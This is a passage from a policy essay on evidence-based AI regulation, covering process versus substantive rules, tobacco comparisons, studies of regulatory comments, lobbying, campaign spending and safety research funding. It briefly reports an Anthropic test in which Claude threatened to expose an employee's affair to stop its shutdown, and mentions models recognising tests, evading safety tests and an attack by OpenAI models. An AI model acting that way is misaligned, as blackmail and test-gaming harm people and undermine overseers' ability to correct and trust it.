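Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a good reason to postpone rules that restrict conduct, but they think it is a reason to speed up rules that produce information.

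A calculation with made-up numbers shows why the two kinds of rule need different amounts of evidence. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new type of AI system is dangerous. If it is, it will do $100 billion of damage, which a ban costing $20 billion would prevent. The expected benefit of a ban is:

0.1 × $100 billion = $10 billion

That is half of what the ban costs, so legislators should not pass it yet. But suppose that a reporting rule costing $0.1 billion would reveal in time whether the system was dangerous, and that legislators would then ban it only if it was. The expected net benefit of the reporting rule is:

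0.1 × ($100 billion − $20 billion) − $0.1 billion = $7.9 billion

The reporting rule is well worth passing, even though the evidence is too weak to justify the ban. Its value depends on the reports being accurate and early, and on legislators acting on bad news. Models that recognise when they are being tested could make the reports inaccurate or late.

Casper and colleagues list fifteen measures that would produce evidence, including government registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments, documentation of security and shutdown procedures, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of them as of February 2025. The United States and Britain had each adopted one, a government institute for studying AI risks. California has since required some of the others through SB 53.

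They emphasise compulsory documents because companies otherwise have a reason not to write dangers down. They quote legal advice warning that an engineer's email to a supervisor about a possible design flaw may later implicate the company in a lawsuit. AI developers could draw the same lesson from California's suit against OpenAI.

The distinction between the two kinds of rule is less clear than Casper and colleagues suggest. They describe the cost of mistakenly requiring a company to register a model as practically negligible. That is plausible, but an independent risk assessment costs much more. Another of their measures would let courts compare a company's safety documents with those of its competitors. This resembles the liability Anthropic proposed in 2024, and it would pressure companies to change their practices as well as their documents.

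Companies may also worry that the information will lead to stricter laws. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded legislators, and that a democratic society shouldn't need protection from facts about the products it uses. This is a good answer from the public's point of view, and it also explains why a company that expects its own reports to look bad would oppose even a reporting rule that costs little to follow.

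### What the advocates of evidence asked for

The 2024 article by Bommasani and colleagues does not read like a tobacco company's attempt at delay. They feared that major laws passed without a clear understanding of the risks could do more harm than good, and they saw themselves as between people who wanted strong regulation and people who wanted none. They also wanted more transparency from developers, a system for reporting harm after release, and research on early warnings of dangerous capabilities. They suggested that a government registry of capable models might help, and they proposed a "blueprint" setting out in advance which policies should follow from which findings.

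The 2024 article differed from Casper and colleagues mainly on how soon to act. It called for further study of which models transparency rules should cover and how much developers should disclose. Casper and colleagues would pass such rules now and accept that some companies might do unnecessary paperwork. They also found the article's four milestones too vague to be useful. The first, for example, was a taxonomy of AI risks, but a detailed one already existed. If nobody says how much evidence is enough, people who want to delay can always ask for more.

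A 2024 commentary in Transformer noted that the proposed blueprint resembled the if-then commitments in company safety frameworks, and recommended judging people who call for more evidence by whether they would name concrete triggers for action. But the writer thought it was too early to put particular triggers into law, because too little was known about which capabilities to look for, how to test for them and how to reduce the danger. Someone can therefore have honest reasons for not naming a legal trigger, at least for a while.

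Martin Casado had a more obvious interest in the outcome as a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. Casper and colleagues quote his argument that governments should keep to existing regulation until they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems. But Bommasani and colleagues also recommended studying marginal risk, which is sensible because a chatbot that only repeats what a search engine would find adds little danger.

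In July 2025 the seventeen people who wrote the 2024 article published a new version in the journal *Science* with three more co-authors. They conceded that people had at times used appeals to evidence to justify inaction, gave tobacco and fossil fuels as examples, and cited Casper and colleagues' paper. Rishi Bommasani, the lead author, said in Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025) that they wanted policy to speed up the production of evidence, so that a lack of good evidence would not paralyse legislators.

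The new, firmer recommendations were that governments should require major developers to disclose more about their safety practices, encourage outside testing before release, and protect independent researchers who probe models in good faith. The authors also disclosed their company positions this time, including those at Databricks and World Labs.

By then the two groups largely agreed on what to do next. Fei-Fei Li, who co-wrote both articles and co-founded World Labs, had also helped lead the working group whose recommendations Wiener followed in SB 53. Within about a year of a prominent call for evidence, California had a law that produces some. But the state still lacks the duty of reasonable care that SB 1047 would have imposed, so those who asked for evidence in 2024 got a delay of the stricter rules, whether or not they wanted one.

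### How far AI developers resemble tobacco companies

Tobacco companies hid what they knew about the dangers of their products, whereas several AI developers publicize them. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave its model Claude control of an email account at a fictional company. Claude found out that it was about to be shut down and threatened to expose an employee's affair unless he stopped the shutdown. Anthropic published the result and has also reported that criminals and hackers used Claude. According to Fortune (2025), Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei called for more regulation in the same CBS interview, saying he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies making decisions about AI.

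In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues wrote that they did not mean to suggest that AI companies had the same motives as tobacco or oil companies. Some commenters on their draft still thought the comparison was unfair, because AI companies publish safety reports and invite outsiders to attack their models.

But publicity about danger does less harm to an AI company than it would have done to a tobacco company. Evidence that cigarettes cause cancer gives smokers a reason to stop buying them, while evidence that a model could help someone make a biological weapon also shows that the model is very good at biology. Logan Graham, who runs Anthropic's testing team, told CBS News that the same capabilities could usually help to make vaccines. Some critics say that Amodei exaggerates the risks to benefit Anthropic's business. In September 2026 the British politician Darren Jones mentioned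 claims of "marketing hype" ahead of share sales by AI companies, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

A company gains much less from publicising the failures of its own safeguards, so it is more likely to disclose those selectively. California accuses OpenAI of disclosing only some of its failures during testing. The California report cites a 2024 openness index in which major developers averaged 47% for disclosing risks and 31% for disclosing what they did to reduce them. Casper and colleagues' point about biased evidence is therefore well supported, but it applies more to remedies than to hazards. The public hears a lot about what AI might do but has less information to judge whether a company's precautions work.

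The tobacco dispute was mainly about whether the hazard was real. Once people accepted that smoking caused cancer, the remedy was obvious, though quitting was hard. With AI, much of the disagreement is about which safeguards work, and a developer who says nobody knows which ones do may be describing the research accurately. *The science of spin* defines manufactured doubt as deliberately misrepresenting "knowable facts and empirical evidence". An honest statement that safety tests are unreliable doesn't fit that definition, even when it helps the company making it.

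The contrast isn't complete, because doubt about remedies also mattered in the tobacco debate. In August 1967 E. Cuyler Hammond of the American Cancer Society told a Senate committee that researchers were a long way from objective evidence that cutting tar and nicotine made cigarettes less harmful. Opponents then used his statement to argue against compulsory tar and nicotine labels. The statement may have been accurate, but it was a poor argument against telling smokers what was in their cigarettes.

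Seat belts are a better historical match for the adoption-gap framing. Volvo introduced the modern three-point belt in 1959, but the US government did not require seat belts in new cars until 1968, partly because the car industry resisted. Legislators could name the device they wanted, as Judge Hand could with the tugboats' radios, but they can do that for only some AI safeguards.

### What a request for evidence reveals about motive

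Casper and colleagues close with a remark by S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who called a demand for scientific proof "usually the first reaction of the guilty". Green may have been right about guilty companies, but honest scientists also routinely ask for proof, so the demand alone is weak evidence of guilt.

Some people who warn about AI use the same language. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei criticised the alarmists of 2023 and 2024 who had "called for extreme actions without having the evidence that would justify them". An industry can also resist regulation without asking for evidence. According to Time's *Tobacco*, the cigarette companies' defenders at a 1964 hearing on cigarette warnings did not dispute that smoking endangered health, and argued on other grounds, such as economics.

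How people respond to rules about information is a better guide to their motives. Someone who sincerely wants more evidence should usually support a rule that costs little and would produce that evidence or make it public. The tobacco industry's side often failed this test. A statement in the record of the 1964 House hearings, *Cigarette Labeling and Advertising*, expressed doubt that there was "sufficient definitive information" even for a warning label, and concern about damage to "a basic American industry".

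AI developers have done better than tobacco and fossil fuel companies, though unevenly. In 2024 Anthropic accepted a duty to publish safety plans but resisted strict rules requiring that outsiders be able to reproduce its tests. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which would have produced a good deal of information, but by late 2026, after its models' attack on Hugging Face, it had come to support mandatory monitoring.

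The case for rules that produce information doesn't depend on anyone acting in bad faith. In the reporting rule example, the expected benefit is $7.9 billion even if every developer is honest, because nobody yet knows whether the system is dangerous. The history of tobacco adds a reason for someone outside the company to check the reports. British tobacco companies signed a voluntary agreement to restrict marketing that reached children, and researchers later found that children were still widely exposed to such marketing.

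## Counts, interviews and spending: what systematic studies show about interests and argument

Anyone who looks hard enough can find a letter or a historical case that fits their view of the AI industry. Researchers can reduce this problem by choosing a set of documents in advance and counting what appears across the whole set. In November 2026, Tran and colleagues did this with comments about AI that companies, universities and others had sent to US agencies.

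Federal agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule, invite public comments and consider them before deciding. They also invite comments when they are only gathering information. Tran and colleagues used these comments to examine the theory of information capture, in which companies gain control over a regulator's decisions by submitting large amounts of complex technical material. If companies were doing this through public comments, their comments should contain more evidence than anyone else's.

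### Who supplies evidence to regulators

The researchers searched the Federal Register, the government's official record of rules and notices, and got 208 results. They kept 40 dockets, the files that agencies open for a proposed rule or a request for information. All focused strongly on AI and had led to some government response, such as guidance or a report. The dockets contained 13,698 comments. The researchers dropped 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals, and then removed near-identical letters from mass campaigns and files with little readable text. That left 2,664 comments.

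A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, extracted the citations, and the researchers checked its work against 101 comments they had marked up by hand. About 80% of the citation text the model extracted matched their markings, and it found between 81% and 90% of what they had marked. These errors would distort the comparison only if the model made more of them for one kind of commenter than another.

The final count was 26,540 citations, of which 54% were to websites, 20% to research articles, 19% to government sources and 6% to legal sources. Simple rules classified most of them. Another model, Claude Opus 5, searched the web to identify many of the rest, and a hand check of 623 of its answers found three mistakes. Classifying the commenters was harder. In a test on 100 organisations, the software chose the right industry code for 84. Such mistakes tend to make groups look more alike than they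 are.

Longer comments contain more citations, so Tran and colleagues used a statistical model to compare comments of equal length and adjust for differences between dockets and between individual organisations. The last column of the table shows each ratio multiplied by the model's estimate for a business comment of typical length.

| Commenter | Citations relative to a business | Expected citations in a typical comment |
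|---|---|---|
| University | 2.40 | 9.6 |
| Civil society organisation | 2.32 | 9.3 |
| Government body | 2.15 | 8.6 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 6.7 |
| Business | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| Individual | 0.62 | 2.5 |

Universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate. Civil society groups cited every kind of source at least twice as often as businesses did. Tran and colleagues also report that universities, governments and civil society groups cited more legal sources than businesses, but in their detailed results only civil society groups (2.2 times the business rate) and trade associations (3.3 times) clearly did so.

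Trade associations usually represent companies. Tran and colleagues suggest that a firm writes informally about its own experience and leaves the legal case to its association. The business row alone therefore understates how much evidence industry supplies.

The researchers did not find that businesses cited their own work more than other commenters did, though they had expected to, because a study of food companies' submissions on public health had found that pattern. More than half of the commenters they could check cited themselves at least once, and 38 of them accounted for 55% of all self-citations. Those 38 were 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations.

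Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture, in which businesses overwhelm regulators with material. Businesses submitted less of this material. The researchers also thought this was hard to reconcile with the industry's calls for evidence-based policy, which they suspect may be a way to delay regulation.

The data don't fully support that suspicion. A company that describes how its own model failed a test has supplied useful evidence without citing anything, and a comment with forty links to news stories may contain very little evidence. The business category also includes every kind of company that commented, so the result may not hold for frontier developers.

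Tran and colleagues did not record which side a commenter was on. A study of tobacco regulation that they cite, by Hemmerich and colleagues, was closer to a test of motive because it separated supporters of a rule from opponents. Opponents of tobacco rules at the Food and Drug Administration relied more on sources that were not peer reviewed or had conflicts of interest. Tran and colleagues found that 42% of the research citations were to preprints, papers that had not yet passed peer review, with no reliable difference between types of commenter. AI researchers of all kinds routinely post preprints, so citing one is a much weaker warning sign in AI than in tobacco research.

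Citation counts also can't show whether opposing sides use the same research. Furnas and colleagues found that the two sides of the party divide cited few of the same papers, and people who comment on AI could be just as divided in what they cite, even if every group cited plenty of research.

It is also unclear how much any of this evidence changed what agencies did. Many of the 40 dockets have not led to a regulation. Tran and colleagues cite Alexander Love's analysis of 854 other federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text.

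### What experts say happens in private

Public comments don't reveal private meetings or evidence that a company decided not to share. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues sought to learn about these through 17 interviews with people who follow AI policy closely. The interviews took place in January and February 2024 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. The interviewees included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, grantmakers and think tank employees, four of them from think tanks in Europe. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI.

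They showed each interviewee a list of ways that an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

| Channel of influence | What it involves | Interviews naming it, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying officials directly, in meetings or at social events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research through funding and access to computing power | 10 |
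| Information management | Withholding information or releasing it selectively | 9 |
| Status | Benefiting from officials' respect for technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
| Media capture | Influencing officials through news coverage | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Giving money, or favours such as speaking invitations | 4 |
| Information overload | Submitting more than officials can assess | 1 |

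Information overload, the channel that public comments would be most likely to reveal, came up in only one interview. Withholding information came up in nine, and one example was how little OpenAI disclosed about GPT-4 compared with its earlier models. So the low citation counts in business comments are compatible with industry influence, if companies gain more by withholding information than by flooding regulators with it, but they are equally compatible with companies having no such plan.

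Several remarks in the interviews concern the adoption-gap framing. One think tank leader said companies selectively shared examples of responsible practice, partly to suggest there was less need for regulation. The former congressional staffer thought large companies might want to turn their existing practices into law, because they would have little more to spend while their competitors had to catch up. The staffer said this more than a year before Anthropic endorsed SB 53 partly because it codified what the company already did.

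The interviewees said less about companies arguing that the science is immature. The arguments against regulation they described were mostly about competition with China, harm to innovation and the economic value of openly released models.

The former staffer also described something very close to selection, in which industry organisations could support "people who genuinely have ideological commitments that happen to line up with theirs" and so did not need to pay anyone to change their mind. If this is common, looking for insincere academics would miss most of the industry's influence on academia.

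The counts are a rough guide. Fifteen mentions of agenda-setting show that experts thought it important, but they don't establish that it changed any particular law. The list may also have reminded interviewees of channels they would not have thought of themselves. Most interviewees did not believe US AI policy had been captured by then. They worried more about weak or absent rules than about large companies using strict rules to keep out competitors, a concern that came up in only three interviews.

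### How talk of risk differs by setting

Wei and colleagues also noted that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (Batzdorfer and Santagiustina, 2026) examined the European Commission's 2020 and 2021 consultations on the AI Act and found that such differences are difficult to measure on a large scale.

Batzdorfer and Santagiustina examined 348 cases in which a company, public body or other stakeholder had both written a free-text submission and answered survey questions about how much AI's risks concerned it. They had a language model score each text from 0 to 5 for concern about safety, concern about rights, and the importance it gave to being able to explain an AI system's decisions. They ran the model five times and got almost identical scores.

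The scores barely correlated with the survey answers. The correlations were 0.03 for safety, 0.18 for rights and 0.10 for explanations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A researcher who had checked only that the model gave consistent answers would have trusted a measure that was almost unrelated to how concerned the stakeholders said they were.

The mismatch also varied by group. Compared with the rest of the sample, business associations expressed more concern in their texts than in their survey answers, by about one standard deviation. Public authorities showed the opposite pattern, by 0.7 standard deviations. The result for business associations doesn't fit well with the theory that industry simply plays down danger when it writes to regulators. The associations may have wanted to look responsible, or they may have discussed risks because the Commission had asked about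 them.

Batzdorfer and Santagiustina do not treat the gap as evidence of strategy. Their prompt was about whether a text talked about safety risks, while the survey question was about how concerned the stakeholder was, so a long explanation of why a risk is manageable could have scored highly. The texts and the survey answers both went to the Commission, so the gap may come from the format rather than a change of audience. The sample included only 38 business associations and 15 public authorities.

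Companies address a different audience, investors, in their annual reports. For *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) searched more than 30,000 annual reports that US public companies had filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The share of companies mentioning AI as a risk rose from 4% in reports for 2020 to 43% in reports for 2024. The researchers then classified 444 sentences about risk from the AI passages in 50 companies' reports for 2024. The average report had 11 sentences on legal risks, 8 on competition, 5 on harms to society and 2 on reputation.

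None of the 444 sentences was about AI systems having dangerous capabilities. The sample included Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Google's parent company Alphabet, all of which had promised the White House in 2023 that they would test their models for dangerous behaviour. The largest technology companies also tended to attribute harms to other people's misuse of AI and rarely acknowledged that their own systems might contribute.

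So these companies discussed AI's dangers differently with the government and with investors. The law explains some of the difference, because an annual report has to cover risks to the company and its shares, and a danger to the public counts only if it could also hurt the business. Lawyers may also have avoided admitting weaknesses that a plaintiff could quote in court. But Anthropic warned of existential risk in its 2026 filing, which shows that a company can raise the subject with investors.

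### Lobbying and campaign money

In early 2024, interviewees named donations as an important channel in only four of Wei and colleagues' interviews. They would probably name them more often now. OpenAI nearly doubled its spending on federal lobbying to $2.22 million in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic nearly tripled its own to $3.53 million, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, roughly what they had spent in earlier years.

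*OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reports that by the second quarter Anthropic was spending more on lobbying than the chipmaker Nvidia. In the third quarter, Meta spent $5.9 million, more than any other large technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). These totals cover everything a company lobbies about, including data centres and antitrust, so only part of the money concerned safety.

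Much larger sums went into the November 2026 midterms. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counted more than $180 million in donations from AI developers, executives and investors. The money went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections, and to groups that don't have to name their donors. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Most of these super PACs belonged to two rival networks.

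| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation, with one national set of rules that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Major backers | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Anthropic; its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million |
| Spending on Alex Bores | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

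Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit linked to Public First on the condition that none of it be spent on elections, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026).

Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, was running in a Democratic primary for Congress. Sledge, who gives a slightly lower total for the race, found that it accounted for 42% of the two networks' spending on primaries. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated its target without getting an opponent of regulation. The most it spent on a competitive race in November was $4.8 million for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together spent $250 million, and White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, calculated that most of their money in competitive races had supported losing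 candidates.

Spending on this scale shows that the donors have a lot at stake, but it is poor evidence that they are insincere. An investor who believed that state laws would cripple a valuable technology would pay to defeat the laws' sponsors, and so would one who cared only about profit. Likewise, someone who feared a catastrophe would fund candidates who favour strong safeguards, and so might a company that hoped to burden its rivals.

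Campaign spending shows that AI companies and their investors don't share a single interest. People connected with OpenAI and with Anthropic spent millions on opposite sides of the same primary. A study that groups every company under "business" will hide disagreements like this one.

### A study that would code the two framings

None of these researchers recorded whether a speaker described AI safety as an unsolved problem or an unused solution, and no other published study appears to have done so. Tran and colleagues counted sources, Wei and colleagues asked about channels of influence, and the other two teams measured talk of risk. A direct test would have to classify the claims themselves, and it could work like this:

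1. Collect what the same organisations wrote for different readers between 2023 and 2026, such as comments to agencies, letters about bills, technical reports and investor filings. The 2,664 comments would be a good start, because many organisations commented on several dockets.
2. Remove the names and have at least two people classify each claim independently. They would note which risk it concerns, whether the missing knowledge is about the hazard or the remedy, which framing it fits (or both, or neither) and what policy it supports.
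3. Ask a panel of specialists whether a workable remedy for that risk existed at that date. Without this step, a company that changed its framing because the science had changed would look opportunistic.
4. Compare each organisation's claims across audiences, and before and after events that changed its stakes, such as the August 2024 amendments to SB 1047.

A language model could classify far more documents than people could, but the European consultation study is a warning that consistent scores may still be wrong. The researchers would need to check the model's classifications against human ones, and ideally against a confidential survey of people at the same organisations.

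They would also need a comparison group, because anyone writes differently for a legislator than for a technical reader. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 70% of a developer's claims to legislators use the knowledge-gap framing, but only 30% of those in its technical reports do. For university researchers writing about the same risks, the figures are 50% and 40%. The developer's extra shift is:

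(70 − 30) − (50 − 40) = 30 percentage points

The ordinary difference between a letter and a technical report would not explain those 30 points. If the developer was opposing a bill at the time, and the shift shrank after an amendment exempted the developer, interests would be the most likely explanation. Researchers still might not be able to separate deliberate strategy from motivated reasoning, but they could detect selection by following individual authors.

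Choosing the comparison group would be the hardest part. University researchers don't have to comply with AI safety laws, but they have their own reason to stress unsolved problems, which attract grants. If the pursuit of grants had raised the universities' figure for legislators from 40% to 50%, the calculation would understate the developer's shift by 10 points.

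## Researchers and advocates: funding, careers and the value of an unsolved problem

To win a grant, a researcher needs to persuade a funder that a problem matters, that nobody has solved it and that more money would help. Campaigners need someone to petition, so it helps them to say that a particular company could act today and chooses not to.

Critics argue that researchers' need for funding shapes what they say about AI safety. If so, researchers should tend to be moderately pessimistic, because one who said the problem was solved would struggle to renew a grant, and so would one who said it was hopeless. Calling the problem unsolved but solvable helps them keep their funding, though this view may also be true.

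### Who pays for safety research

Philanthropists pay for much of the AI safety research done outside companies. The largest funder by far is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people). Coefficient Giving expected to pass $1 billion in 2026 and committed $352 million in August alone.

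The table gives estimates for six funders from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which counts a somewhat different set of Coefficient's grants.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Mainly Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | A large stake in OpenAI |
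| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Wealthy donors whom it advises |
| Astralis Foundation | No estimate | $100 million | More than a dozen donors; it refuses money from major AI companies and their employees |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Investor Jaan Tallinn, joined in 2026 by Moskovitz |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy |

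Manifund's estimates for the thirteen funders it lists total about $1.85 billion for 2026, though this counts some money twice because funders give to one another. Coefficient accounts for more than half, so its staff's view of what is unsolved matters a great deal to people looking for work in the field.

Government grant programmes are smaller, and companies help fund some of them. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is a fund of over £27 million whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Two US federal research agencies run AI Forge, which offers universities about $1.5 million each for a year's work. Nvidia has promised British researchers computing power that it values at $250 million over five years. These figures exclude what developers spend on their own safety teams.

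Much of the next wave of philanthropy will probably come from people who own shares in AI companies. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees hold about $370 billion in philanthropic assets. Giving away 10% of that each year would amount to $37 billion. The article warns that a fall in AI share prices would cut the budget for scrutinising AI companies just when scrutiny was most needed.

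These donors' interests might also affect which framing they prefer. Someone whose fortune is in Anthropic shares loses nothing by funding alignment research, but could lose a great deal if campaigners won a halt to development. The knowledge-gap framing is safer for that donor to support because its remedy is research.

Some funders have tried to limit such conflicts. Coefficient sometimes invests in AI companies, but by default it donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it has no financial stake in companies its policy work could affect. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, also rejected the idea that it was "the Anthropic Foundation" in an interview, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026).

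### How funders describe the gap

Several of Coefficient Giving's calls for proposals describe missing institutions rather than missing science, which suggests that grant money does not simply reward the knowledge-gap framing. *Project Tailwind*, its call for people to found new safety organisations, refers to "critical, basic problems that no one owns". It points out that aviation has incident investigators, medicine has trial regulators and finance has independent auditors, while AI until recently had nothing similar. This is close to the adoption-gap framing, since other industries already know how to run such institutions.

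Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance likewise covers policy, law and international coordination. But Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation that does alignment research. That grant is a clear example of paying to close a knowledge gap. Applicants can therefore get money from Coefficient whether they call AI safety an unsolved problem or an unused solution.

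Its staff also do not describe money as the main shortage. They wrote in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* that "massive gaps" remained because they and other funders received too few promising applications. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, hiring one fewer person to assess grants usually leaves millions of dollars unspent. An established researcher gains little by exaggerating a problem to a funder that is already encouraging its grantees to spend more.

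Newcomers face much stiffer competition. Manifund describes one 2026 round in which 33 of 581 applicants, about 6%, got money. Another fund supported eight of more than 100 applicants for work on corrigibility, which means an AI's acceptance of correction from people. These applicants have more reason to make their problem sound urgent. All grantees, including well-established ones, depend on donors continuing to believe that AI is dangerous.

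Calls for proposals also rule out some questions before anyone applies. Coefficient Giving automatically filters out Tailwind submissions that don't directly concern catastrophic risks from AI. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), which draws on expert interviews, argues that calls for technical topics discourage research on how people behave around AI, and gives the Alignment Project and an earlier OpenAI grant programme as examples. Cost is a further obstacle, since a purely computational paper can cost less than $1,000, while a rigorous study of people using AI can cost hundreds of thousands.

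So nobody may know whether a safeguard works with real users because nobody paid to find out.

Careers can narrow the range of opinion too. *A genealogy of AI safety* classified events in the field's history and found that the share involving work on foundations and strategy fell from 67% in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026. The share involving technical work rose to about 60%. A few organisations did much of this technical work, and among them Anthropic had the most connections to other organisations. A young researcher who thinks Anthropic should stop building frontier models may therefore be criticising a likely employer or collaborator.

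### Industry money in computer science

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), named after a tobacco industry scheme to recruit sympathetic scientists, is the best-known count of industry funding. It recorded whether each of 267 tenure-track computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto had ever received money from any of fourteen technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The data came mostly from the professors' own websites.

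| Group | Had received a grant or award directly | Had any financial tie, including student funding or a past job |
|---|---|---|
| All professors with known funding | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| Those who had published on AI ethics | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

The 97% figure leaves out 16 ethics researchers whose history Abdalla and Abdalla couldn't establish. If none of the 16 had a tie, the share would be 65%. The definition of a tie is also broad, since an internship ten years earlier counts.

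In Abdalla and Abdalla's data, 48 of the 83 AI professors with known funding had received money directly from companies, which is also 58%. Companies may therefore have been paying for AI research in general rather than singling out ethics researchers. Abdalla and Abdalla say that most academic work comes from well-intentioned people and that they can't show companies meant to influence academics. They worry that repeated contact with a funder can change what a researcher considers a sensible question.

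A newer count gives much lower numbers because it includes only papers that acknowledge a company as a funder. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) examined 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share with industry funding rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Public and non-profit bodies funded about half the papers from 2018 to 2022.

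A professor who once held a Google fellowship but is now funded by public grants would count as having a tie in the first study, but would not add to the second study's total. Gnewuch and Ruas also treat their figures as a minimum, because the figures include only funding that papers acknowledge. They found that 12% of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of those with other funding and 2% of those with none. That could mean companies have too much influence over the field, or that they pick good researchers and give them plenty of computing power.

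Neither study covers AI safety specifically, and both stop before the recent growth in safety funding. Counts like these are good evidence of which questions researchers ask. For example, *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that companies tend to concentrate their research on alignment and testing before a model's release, and give less attention to problems after release, such as bias.

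A funder can mislead the public even if every result is correct. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that funders pay 100 teams to look for ways in which models evade safety tests, and 10 teams to check whether cheap existing safeguards prevent harm. If half the teams in each group find what they are looking for, there will be 50 papers about evasion and 5 about safeguards that work. A reader who counted papers might conclude that failures were ten times as common as successes, when the ratio only reflects how many teams were funded to look for each.

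The tobacco industry's research council paid for a lot of good science, but mostly on subjects unrelated to the health effects of smoking. Its lawyers also looked for projects that might blame lung cancer on something else, such as keeping pet birds. A reader who knew only who had funded a bird study would have good reason to ask why it existed, but would still have to read it to learn whether its conclusion was wrong.

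### Whether talk of extinction helps the industry

Some critics think AI companies benefit when researchers warn about existential risk, which in this debate mostly means human extinction. Deepak P (2024), in *AI Safety*, argued that governments and corporations drove the sudden enthusiasm for AI safety in 2023, with little involvement from academics. He thought the label could make harmful systems look respectable. For instance, an AI system could reject a job applicant for reasons tied to race without anyone noticing, and still pass as "safe".

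This criticism relates to the choice between the two framings. Controlling a superhuman AI is an unsolved problem, while remedies for some current harms, such as telling people why a system rejected them, are more readily available. If legislators concentrate on the unsolved problem, companies may escape pressure to do what they already can.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed this "Distraction Argument" from articles and interviews. The argument is that talk of existential risk has four effects that draw attention away from the harm AI does now. Swoboda and colleagues asked whether each effect exists, whether the talk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

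| Alleged effect | Does it exist? | Did talk of existential risk cause it? | Would it distract from current harms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes: funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion | They found no evidence; the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation | Not necessarily, since investment can support work on both |
| Executives dominate policy debate and ask to regulate themselves | Partly, but many academics and others also take part | Probably not: executives dominate debates in other industries, where they usually play down risk | It could, but companies do this anyway |
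| Companies steer discussion toward future risks | Little evidence: Google, for example, publicly withdrew an image generator over biased results | Unlikely: OpenAI staff alleged that it had restricted them from reporting risks at all | Perhaps, if companies dismissed current harms |
| Politicians concentrate on future AI | Mostly not: Newsom signed bills on deepfakes | No: he vetoed the bill about catastrophic risk | In principle |

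Swoboda and colleagues argue persuasively that people bought and invested in chatbots mainly because the chatbots were useful, and that worry about extinction grew as the products improved. But they offer this as a plausible alternative cause and don't measure its effect, so talk of danger may still have added to the excitement.

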